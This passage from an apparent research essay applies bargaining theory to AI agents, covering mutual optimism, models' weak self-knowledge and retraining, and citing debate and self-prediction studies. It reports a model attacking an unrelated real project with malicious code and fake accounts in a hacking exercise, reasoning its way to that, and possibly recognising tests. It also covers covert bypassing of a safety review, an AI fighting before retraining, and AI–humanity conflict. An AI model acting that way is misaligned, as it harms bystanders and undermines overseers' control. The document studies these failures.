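Knowing its own capability gives an agent an informational advantage only if others can't predict its performance equally well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how the accuracy of twelve models varied across subjects. When they showed each model the exact questions and asked it to predict its own accuracy, the correlation with its actual accuracy was 0.43. When they asked it to predict the accuracy of capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.40. Averaging the other models' measured accuracy gave a correlation of 0.83.

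An opponent with test results from similar systems might therefore know better than the agent which tasks the agent will find hard. Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model, so a model could have little private information about which subjects it would find hard. But these correlations don't measure overall strength, and an agent might still know privately that it is stronger than its peers.

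Other research casts doubt on whether models have special knowledge of their own abilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a model was not consistently better than other models at predicting whether its answers were correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) warns that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge, because models tend to find the same questions hard, which helps one model predict another's success. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that models have some privileged knowledge of how they will behave, but that is different from knowing whether they will succeed.

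Asking a model for a probability may also miss some of the information it has about its own performance. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models' reports of their effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small, untrained Qwen agents scored between 0.74 and 0.88 at telling harder tasks from easier ones, but between 0.40 and 0.53 at predicting from the start which attempts at the same task would succeed.

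Weak self-knowledge changes the bargaining problem. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and A can't tell which. If B knows its strength, Fey and Ramsay's threshold for guaranteeing peace is a total cost of 0.2, as in the earlier example. If B has only a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, a hopeful B should put its chance of winning at

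0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

and the threshold falls to 0.5 + 0.54 − 1, or 0.04. Peace is then much easier to guarantee, provided B allows for how unreliable its hunch is. If B instead overestimates its chances by 20 points, as models often do on engineering tasks, a hopeful B expects to win with probability 0.74. The threshold rises to 0.24, higher than if B had known its strength exactly.

B's behavior also reveals less about its strength. If B refuses an offer only when it is hopeful, a refusal raises A's estimate of the chance that B is strong from 50 to 60 per cent. A could be certain that B was strong after a refusal if B knew its strength and refused only when it was strong.

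## What happens when both sides overestimate themselves?

The studies of self-prediction mostly tested models without an opponent. If two agents in a dispute both overrate themselves, their errors add up, and there may be no settlement that both would accept.

### When no settlement is left

Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b be B's estimate of its own. A expects a − cA from conflict and B expects b − cB, and neither will settle for less. They are dividing a prize of size 1, so a settlement can satisfy both only if

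(a − cA) + (b − cB) ≤ 1, or a + b ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

Suppose each agent gives itself a 75 per cent chance of winning and would lose 0.2 by fighting. Each therefore insists on at least 0.55, so together they want 1.10. Their estimates add up to 1.5, above the limit of 1.4. Only one can win, so a conflict will leave them with 0.6 between them, a little over half of the 1.10 they expect.

Two agents are mutually optimistic when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than one, but they may still be able to reach a deal. If each puts its chance at 65 per cent and expects conflict to cost it 0.20 of the prize, each will accept 0.45, so they can split the prize evenly. A deal can also be impossible without either side being sure of winning. If conflict costs each agent 0.05, and A puts its chance at 90 per cent while B puts its own at 30 per cent, no split is acceptable to both, even though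 B expects to lose.

If both agents overestimate their chances of winning by the same amount, no settlement is acceptable to both once that amount exceeds the average of their costs of fighting. The models in OWE-Bench overestimated their engineering scores by 21 points on average. Two agents that overestimated their chances of winning by that much could settle only if their costs averaged at least 0.21. One agent's error can also be enough to prevent a settlement. If the odds are even and each agent's cost is 0.2, agent B can't settle with an agent A that puts its own chances at 95 per cent, even if B judges the odds correctly. Shared ignorance doesn't prevent a settlement, because two agents with the same information and the same prior arrive at estimates that add up to one.

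### Can rational agents both expect to win?

Blainey argued that wars begin when the two sides disagree about their relative strength, and this is among the most widely accepted explanations of war. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational agents would never fight for this reason if both must agree to fight.

They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each player also pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and won't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can only tie or lose. Neither plays with a 4, then, which means a 5 can also only tie or lose. That leaves the sixes, but two players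 with sixes would tie and still pay the fee, so neither player should agree to play, whatever they roll.

The general proof averages over all the situations in which the two agents fight. Their average chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the average shares they would get by settling. Since fighting also takes something from each agent, at least one of them would do better on average by settling, and a rational agent will work this out from its opponent's willingness to fight.

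The proof assumes that both sides have a common prior, and that each knows a conflict is coming and knows that the other knows. It also assumes that either side can stop the conflict by asking to settle. The result doesn't require perfect reasoning, and still holds if agents ignore bad news or fail to draw conclusions from the absence of news. It fails for some more serious errors. Fey and Ramsay show that a model with such errors is equivalent to one in which rational agents start from different priors, so some differences in priors can lead to war.

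### When either side can attack

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that the result comes from giving each side a veto over the conflict. An agent with a veto can impose terms on an opponent who would rather fight than accept them. They illustrate this with a model in which one side is content with the current division and the other is not. When they let the contented side answer every refusal by reopening talks, war never occurs, but the discontented side never gets a concession, however strong it is.

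In one model, agent A makes a single offer, and agent B either accepts it or fights. A counts as optimistic if it thinks B is likely enough to be weak to justify a risky demand, and B counts as optimistic if B is strong. Conflict occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

This definition is looser than the condition for having nothing to agree on. In an earlier example, A's chance of winning was 0.6 against a strong B and 0.68 against a weak one, and the two sides' costs added up to 0.12. If A thinks B is 75 per cent likely to be weak, it puts its own chance of winning at 0.66, while a strong B knows that its own is 0.4. These add up to 1.06, below the limit of 1.12. Both sides therefore prefer some settlements to conflict, and they fight because A gambled on getting more.

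When the costs of fighting are lower or the gap between a strong and a weak B is wider, hidden capability can rule out any deal that both sides would accept. This is the lemons condition, under which A would rather fight than offer every B the terms a strong B would require. In the earlier example of that condition, fighting to the end was worth 0.465 to A and 0.65 to a strong B, so they would need at least 1.115 between them to settle.

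Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. When a strong B refuses A's demand, A learns that B is strong and stops being optimistic. A would now like to offer more, but the model's rules don't allow it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A loses its optimism only because B has just two types. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If A initially gives the strongest type a probability of 0.2 and the middle type one third, it makes an offer that only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A still thinks the middle type is more likely than the strongest, and puts its own chance of winning at about 0.41. If B is in fact the strongest type, A's estimate and B's estimate of 0.75 add up to 1.16 just before the fighting starts.

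Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, remove the veto and let either side attack. Their example involves a new weapon such as poison gas. Each of two countries is equally likely to have gas, only gas masks, or neither. A country with masks beats one with gas 70 per cent of the time and has even odds against one with masks or neither, so if it doesn't know what its opponent has, it gives itself a 57 per cent chance of winning. The alternative to war is an even split, and war costs each country 0.05. Two countries with masks would both seem to prefer war, since their estimates add up to 1.13, more than the 1.10 needed to cover both countries' costs.

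In the only equilibrium, the two optimistic countries stay at peace. A country's decision matters only if the other hasn't attacked, and a country with gas always attacks. An opponent that hasn't attacked therefore has no gas, and the country has an even chance of beating it. War breaks out when a country with gas faces one that has neither gas nor masks and gives itself only a 37 per cent chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is never necessary for war when either side can start one, and sometimes isn't sufficient.

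Debs thinks this sets too strict a standard, because no other accepted cause of war is both necessary and sufficient. Mutual optimism can qualify if a cause is something that makes war more likely. For AI agents, the assumption about who can start a conflict probably matters more. An agent that can launch a cyberattack doesn't need its target's consent, so the 2007 theorem gives little assurance of peace. Its reasoning still applies, because an opponent's readiness to fight is evidence about its strength.

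### Confident or just determined?

That evidence is weaker when the opponent might have another reason to fight. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a country may attack because it is highly resolved, even if it expects to lose. He argues that Russian officials in 1914 lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war.

Suppose B is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. If only a strong B would fight, A can infer from B's refusal to settle that its own chance is 0.3, and A's estimate and a strong B's add up to 1. Now suppose that half of all Bs, strong and weak alike, are resolved enough to fight even when weak. A refusal then raises the probability that B is strong only from 50 to 67 per cent. A puts its own chance at 0.43 and a strong B puts its own at 0.7, so their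 estimates add up to 1.13 even though neither has made a mistake.

B's statements don't settle the matter either. Debs notes that predicting victory helps leaders motivate troops and protect their honor, so they have reason to predict it whatever they believe.

In his 2024 paper, Debs extends the argument to a strong A and a much weaker B that bargain over two periods. A opens with a harsh offer, which B accepts only if B's capability and resolve are both low. If they fight and B survives, A makes a second offer, which is generous if A's resolve is low and tougher if it is high. A hopes B will collapse in the first battle so that A never has to make concessions, while B hopes to survive until A tires of the war. Both can expect to succeed because B can't infer A's resolve from an opening offer that every type of A makes, and A can't tell whether B refused because of its capability or its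 resolve.

This equilibrium exists only if differences in capability affect the weak side's value for conflict more than differences in resolve do, and the reverse is true for the strong side. Success for B also includes getting better terms after a stalemate, which is easier than winning outright.

Debs illustrates the model with the Pacific War. In 1940 the US economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's. Japanese officials recognized in 1941 that they had almost no chance of making the United States surrender, but they hoped that American public opinion might turn against the war. President Roosevelt wanted to destroy Japan's power to make war. The case fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations, and some scholars attribute Japan's decision to go to war to plain overoptimism or fear of long-term decline.

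### Agents that start from different beliefs

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, drop the assumption of a common prior. In their model, two nations disagree about who would eventually win because they have different ideas of how the world works, and each can know the other's view without adopting it. The nations settle when fighting has brought their beliefs close enough together.

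Suppose the stronger side wins 70 per cent of battles and always wins the war, and each side is 70 per cent sure that it is the stronger. Their estimated chances of winning the war add up to 1.4. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value of what they are fighting over by continuing the war, they can settle once the sum falls to 1.2.

| Battles A has won in a row | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum |
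|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 93% | 30% | 1.23 |
| 3 | 97% | 16% | 1.12 |

After A wins three straight battles, a settlement is possible. If the two sides had split their battles evenly, they would disagree as much as they did at the start. A longer war gives the evidence more time to favor one side. Smith and Stam find that disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one.

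Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this approach leaves the disagreement itself unexplained. They compare it to saying that nations fight because they like to. They ask what produces different beliefs if not education, culture or experience, all of which count as information. They also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam suppose. In one example, countries A and B both give A a one-in-three chance of winning, but they have ruled out different possibilities. When both learn the same new fact, B raises its estimate of A's chance to one half, while A's estimate stays the same.

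Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, answer that their approach is useful for studying how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war. For language models, a plausible answer to Fey and Ramsay's question is that training could leave a model with a tendency to favor its own side that isn't based on any information it has about the dispute.

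### Language models that debate each other

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found something like this habit. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's chat model. Each debate had three rounds, and in the first, both models wrote their speeches without seeing the other's case. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, which the researchers asked it to treat as a bet in dollars.

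Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50 per cent. The models' estimates averaged 72.9 per cent after their opening speeches and 83.3 per cent after their closing speeches, even though they had read their opponents' arguments by then. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides ended by putting their own chance of winning above 75 per cent.

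Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate a copy of itself, in three more sets of 60 debates. The last column of the table shows how large the two sides' total costs of conflict would have to be to meet the condition for a settlement if both sides held the average closing estimate.

| Debate | Average after opening | Average after closing | Both sides above 75% | Total cost needed for a deal |
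|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| Copies, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 0.50 |
| The same, with estimates made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 0.14 |

Telling the models that their odds were even removed the bias at first, but some of it came back as they argued. Letting each model see the other's estimates made almost no difference. This is a problem for applying Fey and Ramsay's argument to these models, because a rational agent that saw a confident, equally capable opponent would doubt its own prospects. (A public estimate could be a bluff, but that would be a reason to ignore the opponent's number, not to raise one's own.)

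Confidence varied between models. In debates against copies of themselves, initial confidence in winning was about 55 per cent for DeepSeek's chat model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 43 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models and reasoning models were no better calibrated than others. Prasad and Nguyen also cite a study of college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

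A debate is a poor substitute for a conflict, partly because the models couldn't settle and lost nothing real by being wrong. Persuading judges also differs from defeating an opponent, since a debater can't see its arguments fail the way an attacker can see an attack fail. Each model gave its closing estimate after writing its own last speech but before reading its opponent's, which may account for some of the rise in the estimates. The models are also old, and the evidence that newer ones overrate themselves comes from tasks with no opponent. The debates are better evidence that two models can both favor themselves given nearly the same information than of how large the bias would be in a real dispute.

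### Disagreement between people and AI systems

Goldstein argues that disagreement about the odds is especially likely in a conflict between humanity and AI. Nobody has fought such a war, whereas human rivals have often fought before, sometimes over the same territory. The two sides might fight over access to information or control of parts of the internet, and biological and chemical weapons might not work on machines. AI systems also make decisions far faster than people do and may use surprising strategies in unfamiliar conditions. Because they learn their methods in training, their designers have little insight into how they will pursue a goal.

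All this makes the outcome hard to predict but doesn't by itself make the two sides disagree. Goldstein's stronger argument is that people who assume AI systems will always be docile may not think of them as parties to bargain with, and will in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent. Under the condition above, the two sides could then settle only if the AI put its own chance no higher than their total costs. If each side's costs were 0.2, an AI that put its chance at 45 per cent would reject any offer humanity was willing to make. Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when both sides know so little about what AI systems can do.

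To reduce the danger, he proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AI systems to analyze information much as people do. The debates suggest that the second proposal has a limit, since two copies of the same model analyze information in the same way and still both expected to win. Similar reasoning can remove disagreements about the facts, but it won't help if each side applies the same bias in its own favor.

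### Remedies for bias

Disclosure won't help two agents that have already seen the same evidence and still disagree. A right to call off the conflict and settle, as in Fey and Ramsay's model, wouldn't help them either, because neither would want to use it.

One remedy is for the agents' principals to instruct them to bargain from an outsider's forecast that both sides accept, rather than from their own estimates. The debates in which the researchers stated the odds offer some support for this, since the models' opening estimates averaged exactly 50 per cent. But their confidence then gradually rose, so telling agents to treat the forecast as fixed would probably work better than mentioning it once. If an agent had a long enough record against similar opponents, its principal could also subtract its usual overestimate from its forecasts.

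Shared tests can correct the agents' beliefs, much as battles do in Smith and Stam's model but without the damage. Suppose the odds are even, but each agent puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent, as firmly as if it had won 15 of 20 earlier contests. They then split a series of simulated contests evenly. If fighting would do each agent damage worth 0.2 of what is at stake, six contests bring their estimates close enough for a deal. If the damage would be only 0.05, they need 80. Agents that were ten times as sure of themselves would need about ten times as many.

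Overconfident agents may even be eager to take such tests. In this example, with costs of 0.2, no fixed division satisfies both agents, since each wants at least 0.55. But suppose they agree in advance to divide the prize in proportion to their wins in 400 simulated contests. Each expects to receive 0.75, so both prefer this to fighting. If each wins half the contests, each gets 0.5. By then, each puts its chance of winning a real conflict at about 51 per cent, so it expects only 0.31 from fighting and has no reason to break the agreement.

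This works only if both agents accept beforehand that the simulation resembles the real conflict, and still accept it when the results disappoint them. An agent that explained away every simulated defeat would still expect 0.55 from fighting and would reject its half of the prize.

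## What if an AI system does not know its own values?

Simulated contests can correct an agent's view of its strength but not of its resolve, so an agent may enter a dispute without knowing how much it would give up to win. This can make a settlement easier to reach, but it also makes the agent's threats unreliable, and an opponent may come to know the agent's limits better than the agent does.

### A bargain with an agent that doesn't know its resolve

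Suppose A and B have even odds of winning, and conflict costs A 0.1. B's cost ratio is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and neither side knows which. B's expected cost ratio is 0.20, so conflict is worth 0.30 to it and it accepts any offer of at least that much. A offers 0.30 and keeps 0.70.

B would hold out for at least 0.45 if it learned that its ratio was 0.05, but would accept as little as 0.15 if it learned that the ratio was 0.35. Learning its ratio can therefore lead B to reject a settlement that both sides would otherwise have accepted, such as one that gives B 0.40, even though A would still concede up to 0.60 rather than fight.

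If B learns its ratio in private, A has to guess it. B would accept an offer of 0.45 whatever its ratio, which would leave A with 0.55. B accepts an offer of 0.15 only half the time, but that offer gives A 0.625 on average, so A makes it and half of these disputes end in conflict. Like an agent that secretly tests its strength, B gains nothing from the knowledge, since it still averages 0.30.

B does better if it learns a little about its own resolve. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026) studies a buyer who decides how much to find out about her own valuation before a seller names a price. The seller knows which test she chose but not its result. In the example, suppose A knows B has run a test of its own resolve that is right 80 per cent of the time. B then holds out for either 0.39 or 0.21, depending on the result, and A does best to offer 0.39.

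| What B knows about its ratio | A's offer | Chance of conflict | B's average payoff | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.39 | 0% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| The exact ratio | 0.15 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.625 |

This depends on A's view of the test. If A thinks there is more than a 54 per cent chance that the test made B less demanding, it offers 0.21, and B fights if the test in fact made it more demanding. In the paper on buyers, the buyer handles this kind of disagreement by choosing the test that protects her best in the worst case.

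These figures assume that B knows what the prize is worth to it and is unsure only of its losses. Suppose instead that B knows conflict would cost it $7 but is unsure whether the prize is worth $140 or $20 to it, which gives the same two ratios of loss to prize. The prize is worth $80 on average, so B should hold out for 0.5 − 7/80, or about 0.41. An agent that is unsure of its goals may therefore bargain harder than one that is unsure of its losses, because the case in which it values the prize highly has more weight in the average.

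If B doesn't know its own resolve, it can't disclose it, and a costly signal would show only what B believes about its resolve. Even an honest threat may turn out to be empty, because B can sincerely say that it will fight if offered less than 0.30 and then give up once it discovers how much fighting hurts it.

An AI agent might not know its own values because it predicts its own choices poorly, or because its preferences change with the context. Its developer might also retrain it before the dispute is over. If it bargains for a principal, it may not know what the principal wants.

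### Can models predict their own choices?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn. They asked models to predict features of answers the models had not yet given, such as the second character, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Models not trained on this task did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

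The researchers then trained each model, and a second model, on 30,000 examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, getting 49.4 per cent right compared with Llama's 36.6 per cent.

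The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would abandon its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", which is a much closer test of resolve. Llama was correct 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. The models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the tone of a film review they would write, and a dispute over many rounds is longer than a review.

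Other researchers doubt that even the successful results show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict another badly simply because they were trained differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no additional advantage when predicting themselves. If that is right, an opponent running on a closely related model would have most of the agent's own advantage in predicting the agent's behavior.

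Blandfort and Pawar, whose results on capability came up earlier, also asked twelve models to predict how they would behave in situations such as being pressured to lie or having a chance to cheat on a task. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behavior across their nine evaluations.

| What the predictor had to go on | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
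| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (the same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's record in related situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (a different model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |

Frontier models were not detectably better at this than smaller ones, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. The models also predicted less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, it said never, whatever the subject. An agent that judged its resolve this way would overestimate it.

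### Do models have consistent preferences?

An agent can only know its values if it has fairly stable ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models have such values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each choice with the options in both orders and fitted a single scale of value to the results.

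The scale fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

An agent that ranks outcomes consistently can still misjudge its own patience. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and found that it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. A hyperbolic discounter minds a delay much more when it starts today than when it starts next year. Such an agent could expect to stay patient through a long dispute and then lose patience when the dispute begins.

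Rankings also don't show what an agent would sacrifice for the outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking exercise with seven models, and the fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then entered the models in writing competitions and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one prompt named an outcome the model ranked high and the other named one it ranked low.

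Judges who could not see the prompts preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Telling the models that the competition was important improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were able to do better work.

This test is more relevant to bargaining than a test of consistency is, but writing a better essay is not obviously a loss to a model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models had the most consistent preferences, but the only OpenAI model Zhou and Ackerman tested was the small GPT-5.4 mini.

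To judge its own resolve, an agent should probably look at the gambles it has taken. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do.

But small changes in context can alter those actions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of odd behavior by editing prompts and rerunning the models. They traced one model's help in covertly bypassing a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model turned a light comedy into a tale of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted" instead of "I love being accepted". If wording can change a model's conduct this much, an agent may have no single cost ratio to discover.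 Its ratio may depend on how its principal phrases the instructions, just as GPT-5.2's willingness to escalate in Payne's games depended on a deadline.

### Does conduct match stated judgment?

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during a hacking exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, which had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

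Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation to test whether that mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

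With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

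The researchers asked the model to judge the attack, not to predict what it would do, so this is not a direct test of self-prediction. But anyone who had estimated the model's limits from its answers, including the model itself, would have been wrong, because the answers suggested that harming a bystander would matter a lot to it and its conduct suggested otherwise.

The model's reasoning was also one-sided. Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded, from any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make continuing acceptable. Mythos 5 reached that conclusion more often the longer it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. An agent with the same habit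 might underestimate how bad a conflict would be by its own standards, increasingly so as the conflict went on.

### When a developer retrains the agent

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in only 0.3 per cent. Better training may explain the difference, or the newer model may have been better at recognizing a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while more recent Anthropic models considered this much more often. Either way, an opponent that had studied Mythos 5 would have learned little about how Mythos 5.1 behaves in such tests.

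A model's self-knowledge may partly keep up with retraining. Binder and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples of another model's behavior, without telling it how its own behavior had changed. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new behavior 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 per cent. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own conduct, the training changed that conduct, so the models partly described how they used to behave.

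An AI that expects to be retrained can also have a reason to fight early. Suppose B knows that its ratio is 0.05, but its developer is about to raise it to 0.35 by retraining B. A can wait until then and offer 0.15. By B's present values, fighting now is better, because it is worth 0.45. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but saw no sign that the models acted on this aversion.

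### When the principal's wishes are unclear

An agent that bargains for someone else makes the same calculation if it can't tell whether its principal's ratio is 0.05 or 0.35. It will settle for 0.30, and a principal whose ratio is 0.05 may refuse to honor the deal.

Many such agents estimate what a principal wants by querying a language model. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers were consistent. If a model estimates that a client would pay $50 for one bicycle and $80 for another, it should also estimate that the client would pay $30 to swap the first for the second. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. An agent could therefore get two different limits for the same client by asking in two different ways.

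An agent that is unsure of its principal's limits can ask somebody who may know, unlike an agent that is unsure of its own values. But if A finds out that the agent has asked, the dispute moves from the top row of the first table to the bottom row, where half of all disputes end in conflict. A principal may get better terms by giving the agent only a rough idea of their limits than by giving it exact instructions, as long as A knows how rough the idea is.

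### An opponent that knows the agent better

A model's developer, or a rival with access to the model, could run it thousands of times in disputes like this one. Suppose A has done this with B's model and knows B's ratio, while B does not.

If A makes a single final offer, it gains nothing from knowing whether B is tough or soft. B acts on its own estimate of its ratio and refuses anything below 0.30, whatever the true ratio is. A wants B to accept as little as possible, so it offers 0.30 in both cases.

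A gains more if it can show B the record. If the record proves that B's ratio is 0.35, B lowers its demand to 0.15. A would rather hide a record showing that the ratio is 0.05, but if B knows that A has a record, B infers from A's silence that B is the tough type and holds out for 0.45. In this reversed form of unraveling, B learns its own resolve from what its opponent withholds. The two always settle, whereas they fought half the time when only B knew its ratio. If B can't be sure that A has a record, A's silence is weaker evidence, as the manager's silence is in Dye's model.

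B can also learn about itself from A's offers. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), an informed seller's price can change what the buyer thinks the goods are worth. Suppose a conflict would last long enough for B to discover its losses, and B would give up if they were high. A might prefer to let the fighting start if it knew B was soft, but would want to settle at once if it knew B was tough. B should then treat an early, generous offer as a sign of its own toughness and ask for more.

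Bluffing is hard against such an opponent. A can compare any threat with the record, and it may know that B will back down even when B means what it says. B's best defense is to behave consistently as though it had different values. *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (2021) shows that a buyer who does this from the start can mislead any seller who learns from its purchases, but the seller can easily detect an inconsistent imitation. B would have to act tough in every run that A observes. If it can't tell which runs those are, it must act tough all the time, so it will end up in the conflicts that a tough agent would fight.

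So far, though, outsiders' knowledge of models is patchy. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the outside model predicted lying under pressure far better than the models themselves did from the same records, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.21. But its correlations were only −0.12 and 0.22 on two tests of whether agents break the policies they are given, where behavior varied most from model to model. When the researchers ran the models on newly generated scenarios of the same kind, the results had an average correlation of just 0.14 with behavior on the original tests. Running a copy of B thousands of times may therefore reveal little about its resolve unless the runs closely resemble the real dispute.

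Reading a copy's internal workings may not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity. The agent was no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behavior with the tools than with the transcript alone.

Current models may also fail to exploit what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models haggled with only one side knowing the other's limit, and the uninformed side did better. Its opening demands went beyond its opponent's true limit in 66 to 71 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides were informed. The informed side also conceded more than it did when both were informed. The paper likens this ignorance to committing to a tough position. The uninformed side knew its own limit but not its opponent's, so the comparison with B is loose. Still, the result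 shows that better information doesn't automatically bring bargaining power.

### Agreements that adjust

Suppose A and B agree that B will get a share of 0.30 while neither knows B's ratio, and B later discovers that the ratio is 0.05. Conflict is now worth 0.45 to B, so B has a reason to break the agreement. If B's share were fixed at 0.45 instead, B would have no reason to break the agreement whatever it learned, but A would keep only 0.55.

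The agents could instead agree that B will get 0.45 if its ratio turns out to be 0.05, and 0.15 if it turns out to be 0.35. B still averages 0.30 and A 0.70, and B never has a reason to fight. The adjustment has to depend on evidence that both sides can check, such as a set of trial disputes they have designed together, because B would always claim the lower ratio if its word were enough. The Mythos 5 case suggests that these trials should record what B does during long tasks, since its answers to questions could be misleading. The trials would fail if B recognized them and acted tough to get the larger share.

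Retraining is easier to write into an agreement, because the parties may be able to verify that a new version has replaced the old one. But if B gets better terms whenever a new version is tougher, its developer has a reason to make it tougher. A safer clause would reopen talks after retraining and keep the old terms in force until both sides agree on new ones.

Another option is to divide the prize in stages. *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (2017) shows that bidders in repeated auctions who don't know what an item is worth to them can learn to bid almost as quickly as if they had full information. B could similarly learn how much it values the prize from the portions it receives. But it would not learn how bad conflict is for it without fighting. A might also see that B places little value on its portions and push for harsher terms in later stages, as in the ratchet effect.

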